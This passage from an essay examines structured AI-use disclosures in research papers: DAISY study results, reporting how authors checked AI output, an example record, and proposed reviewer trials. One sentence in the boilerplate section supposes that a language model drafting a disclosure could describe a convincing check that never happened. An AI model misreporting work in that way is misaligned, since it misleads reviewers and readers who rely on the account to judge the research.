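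Ahmetoglu and colleagues tested DAISY with 31 researchers. Each chose a paper they had helped to write and composed an AI-use statement for it without help. They then filled in the DAISY form and could edit the statement it produced. The researchers scored every statement for six elements that publishers commonly ask for:

| Share of statements that included | Written without help | Produced by DAISY | Produced by DAISY, then edited |
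|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% | 77% |
| Version of the tool | 19% | 42% | 42% |
| Where in the paper AI was used | 16% | 81% | 74% |
| Purpose | 77% | 84% | 77% |
| Extent of AI use | 13% | 74% | 71% |
| Authors' responsibility for the content | 16% | 81% | 77% |
| **Average number of elements, out of six** | **1.90** | **4.42** | **4.19** |

The unaided statements were poor even though the participants had just read a definition that listed most of these elements. With DAISY, the average length rose from about 260 characters to 388. Participants rated how comfortable they would be using each statement in a real paper, from 0 to 10. The average was 6.7 for their own statements, 7.2 for DAISY's and 8.0 for the edited ones, but the differences were not statistically significant. Fifteen people preferred the edited statement, nine preferred their own and seven preferred DAISY's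 unedited one.

As Ahmetoglu and colleagues acknowledge, a form that prompts people for the missing parts is almost certain to produce more complete statements. Everyone also wrote their own statement first, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt. None of the six elements concerned checking, so a statement could get full marks without mentioning whether anybody had verified the AI's work.

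One participant's statements illustrate what a form can achieve. The statement written without DAISY mentioned only grammar edits and added, "All content was written and reviewed by the authors." The one written with DAISY disclosed that AI had also drafted or rewritten some text and generated or revised several figures or tables. A reviewer who read only the first statement would have had no reason to check the figures.

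The same pair of statements shows the risk of prompting people with examples. The participant named the model as GPT-4o in the first statement and as ChatGPT 5.2, the example displayed in DAISY's form, in the second. The participant may have corrected a mistake or copied the example. Ahmetoglu and colleagues warn that their examples may have influenced the answers.

A fixed list can also lead people to leave out uses it doesn't name. DAISY had no category for finding or summarising literature, which ICLR's list of mandatory disclosures also omits. Only three participants added this use when editing their statements, although ten had said they used AI for literature in their research generally. Some of the other seven may not have used it this way for the paper they chose, but people also tend to assume the categories on a form are complete.

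Weaver, Seghers and colleagues are developing a global standard that may give researchers a common scheme for disclosing AI use. The group includes people who worked on AID and GAIDeT. They planned a second round of consultation, on a set of categories, for July to October 2026, and expect to refine a draft "Vancouver Standard" in late 2026 and early 2027.

### Why a disclosure should report the check

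To judge whether AI made a paper less reliable, a reviewer needs to know how the authors checked the AI's output. The number of errors left in the paper depends on how many the AI made and how many the authors caught, and a statement of AI use covers only the first.

As a hypothetical example, suppose two authors each ask AI for 40 references, and each list includes two bad ones. One author opens every source and catches 90% of the errors, leaving an average of 0.2, while the other opens none and leaves both in. Both can truthfully write "We used ChatGPT to find references". A reviewer with time to check only one of the papers can't tell from these statements that the unchecked paper is likely to contain ten times as many bad references.

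If the authors also reported their checks, the reviewer could choose the second paper. This would also reduce the risk, described earlier, that disclosures steer reviewers towards careful authors' papers.

The requirement might also improve the work before anyone reads it. An author who would have to write "Nobody opened the sources" can open them to avoid the embarrassment, much as advisers turned down conflicts of interest they would have had to disclose. A reported check resembles certification in this respect, but the author describes what was done instead of promising that a required check took place.

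Mirończuk's analysis suggests that the description should distinguish routine delegation, such as formatting, from cognitive delegation, in which an author relies on AI's output to make a substantive decision. The same task can be either. Asking AI for possible references is routine if the author assesses each source independently and doesn't assume that the list is complete, but cognitive if the author lets the AI decide which sources matter. The appropriate check depends on the task and could mean opening sources, testing code or comparing the answer with alternatives.

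Mirończuk does not propose a new reporting requirement and doubts that a fuller statement could prove that an author understands the work. The doubt is reasonable, since an author can truthfully report testing a program without understanding the statistical method it uses. But a reviewer can still benefit from knowing which tests the author did and did not run, even without proof of understanding.

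Even researchers who study disclosure tend to be brief about verification. Ahmetoglu and colleagues used DAISY to write their own statement, in which they disclose that ChatGPT helped write and debug their data analysis code and say that they "reviewed and verified" all AI-generated outputs. They may well have tested the code thoroughly, but a reviewer can't tell from the statement whether they ran it on data with a known answer, recalculated some results by hand or only read it through.

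### Turning a sentence into a record

Leiden Madtrics' *GAIDeT* gives "We used ChatGPT to improve clarity" as an example of a statement that is too vague. The table shows, with invented details, how an author could turn it into a record that a reviewer can use. The imagined paper reports a survey which found that people who walked more had less back pain, and one of its authors, Priya Mehta, used ChatGPT to edit the text.

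| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Shortening and rewording text written by the authors | Look for changes in meaning. There is no reason to re-run the statistics because of this use. |
| Tool | ChatGPT, with the model version and dates of use | Look up known faults in that version, or trace the paper if someone finds a fault later. |
| Extent | The abstract and discussion, about 900 of the paper's 6,000 words | Compare the claims in those two sections with the results. |
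| Responsible person | Priya Mehta | Ask Mehta to explain any sentence whose meaning seems to have changed. |
| Check performed | Compared all 61 changed sentences with the previous draft, looking for altered numbers, lost caveats and new causal claims. Reversed four changes. | Repeat the comparison for a few sentences. Check the citations separately, because Mehta did not. |
| Evidence kept | The prompt, and a copy of the draft with every change marked | Open the marked draft and see whether it matches the entry. |

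Suppose the previous draft read "People who walked more reported less back pain" and the abstract now reads "Walking reduced back pain". The survey can't establish that, because people with bad backs may walk less. A careful reviewer might notice the problem without any disclosure, but a busier one would know from the record to compare the abstract with the results, and could see in the marked draft where the meaning changed. The marked draft also shows that Mehta missed this change, which is a good reason to check more of the 61 sentences.

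The marked draft shows which changes ChatGPT made and which four of them Mehta reversed. Faking an entry would take some effort, but the draft can't prove that Mehta read every sentence.

If the journal gave Mehta a list of tasks, she might remember that ChatGPT had also suggested five references. This use needs a separate entry because comparing drafts would not show whether a cited paper exists or supports the claim. Mehta could record that she opened all five papers, rejected two, and marked the relevant passage in the other three. A reviewer could then read a marked passage and check whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

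At journals that hide authors' names from reviewers, the record could say "Author 2" until publication. The editor could pass questions on.

Reviewers could spot-check larger claims in the same way. Suppose an author claims to have opened all 40 references in a paper but opened only 20, and a reviewer asks for the marked passages from three references chosen at random. There is an 88% chance that the author never opened at least one of the three. If the author skipped only four of the 40, the chance is 28%. Spot checks will therefore usually expose an author who made up most of the record, but they will miss many smaller lapses.

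### Burden, boilerplate and false precision

Ahmetoglu and colleagues estimate that the DAISY form takes five to ten minutes. The record in the example would take longer, especially if Mehta had to reconstruct it months later. Ahmetoglu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants often couldn't remember after a week whether an idea or sentence was theirs or the AI's, particularly when they had worked on it with the AI. Authors would make fewer mistakes if they filled in each entry as they finished the task, and it would be easier because the prompt and drafts would still be at hand.

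Journals could reduce the work by asking everyone to go through a short list of tasks but requiring a full record only where an unnoticed error could change a finding. Mehta's editing would then usually need one line, while AI-written analysis code would need a description of how someone tested it. But a threshold based only on the type of task can exempt uses that should be disclosed. Mirończuk describes a proposal by Resnik and Hosseini to make disclosure mandatory when AI produces evidence, analysis or content that affects a study's conclusions, but optional when AI is used to find references. Reviewers would often want to know about that use too.

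Boilerplate is a more serious problem, because form-based tools can produce it faster than authors can. Ninety-five ICLR submissions already shared an identical statement. Some of Ahmetoglu and colleagues' participants said they would prefer their usual language model to write or polish the disclosure, but the model won't have a full record of the research and could easily describe a convincing check that never happened. Authors would find it harder to rely on standard phrases if they had to give particulars, such as the number of changes they reversed or the location of a file, though these help only if somebody occasionally looks at the file.

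Some fields can also look more exact than they are. DAISY's ratings of low, medium and high have no obvious common meaning, and one participant worried that reviewers would misinterpret words such as "few". Percentages would be no better, because AI may write 2% of a program and get wrong the one line that determines the result. Partin and Hosseini make a similar point about people, writing that the time a task takes doesn't determine its importance. The extent field is most useful to a reviewer when it identifies where AI was used, such as in the discussion section or a particular function in the code.

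A detailed record might also reduce trust in its author more than a vague sentence would, since the news readers described earlier trusted some articles less when the disclosures were detailed. Authors could respond by leaving tasks out of the record. If reviewers reward authors for reporting checks, some will have a reason to be more open and others to exaggerate.

### The evidence still missing

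Nobody seems to have shown that structured AI disclosures lead reviewers to catch more errors. The DAISY study measured what authors wrote, and Ahmetoglu and colleagues leave the question of how reviewers, editors and readers interpret the statements to future research. They also suggest comparing disclosures with logs of what authors did, because a statement can include all six elements and still be false.

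Evidence on other kinds of structured document is mixed. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite evaluations of cards that summarise an AI system's risks and benefits, in which people found information faster and did better on tasks than with narrative reports. But they also cite research that found many model cards (standard summaries of what an AI model can do and how its developers tested it) were incomplete or lacked critical sections.

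A trial could plant errors in papers and show reviewers one of three AI disclosures. One group would see "We used ChatGPT to improve clarity". Another would see a record of which tool was used, for what task and how extensively. A third would see the same record, plus how the author checked the AI's work and the evidence of that check. Some errors should be in the parts AI worked on and some elsewhere, because reviewers with a detailed record may neglect the rest of the paper. For some reviewers in the third group, the record should claim a check that the author evidently didn't do. If those reviewers miss more errors than reviewers who saw no account of a check, reporting verification without auditing it could make oversight worse.
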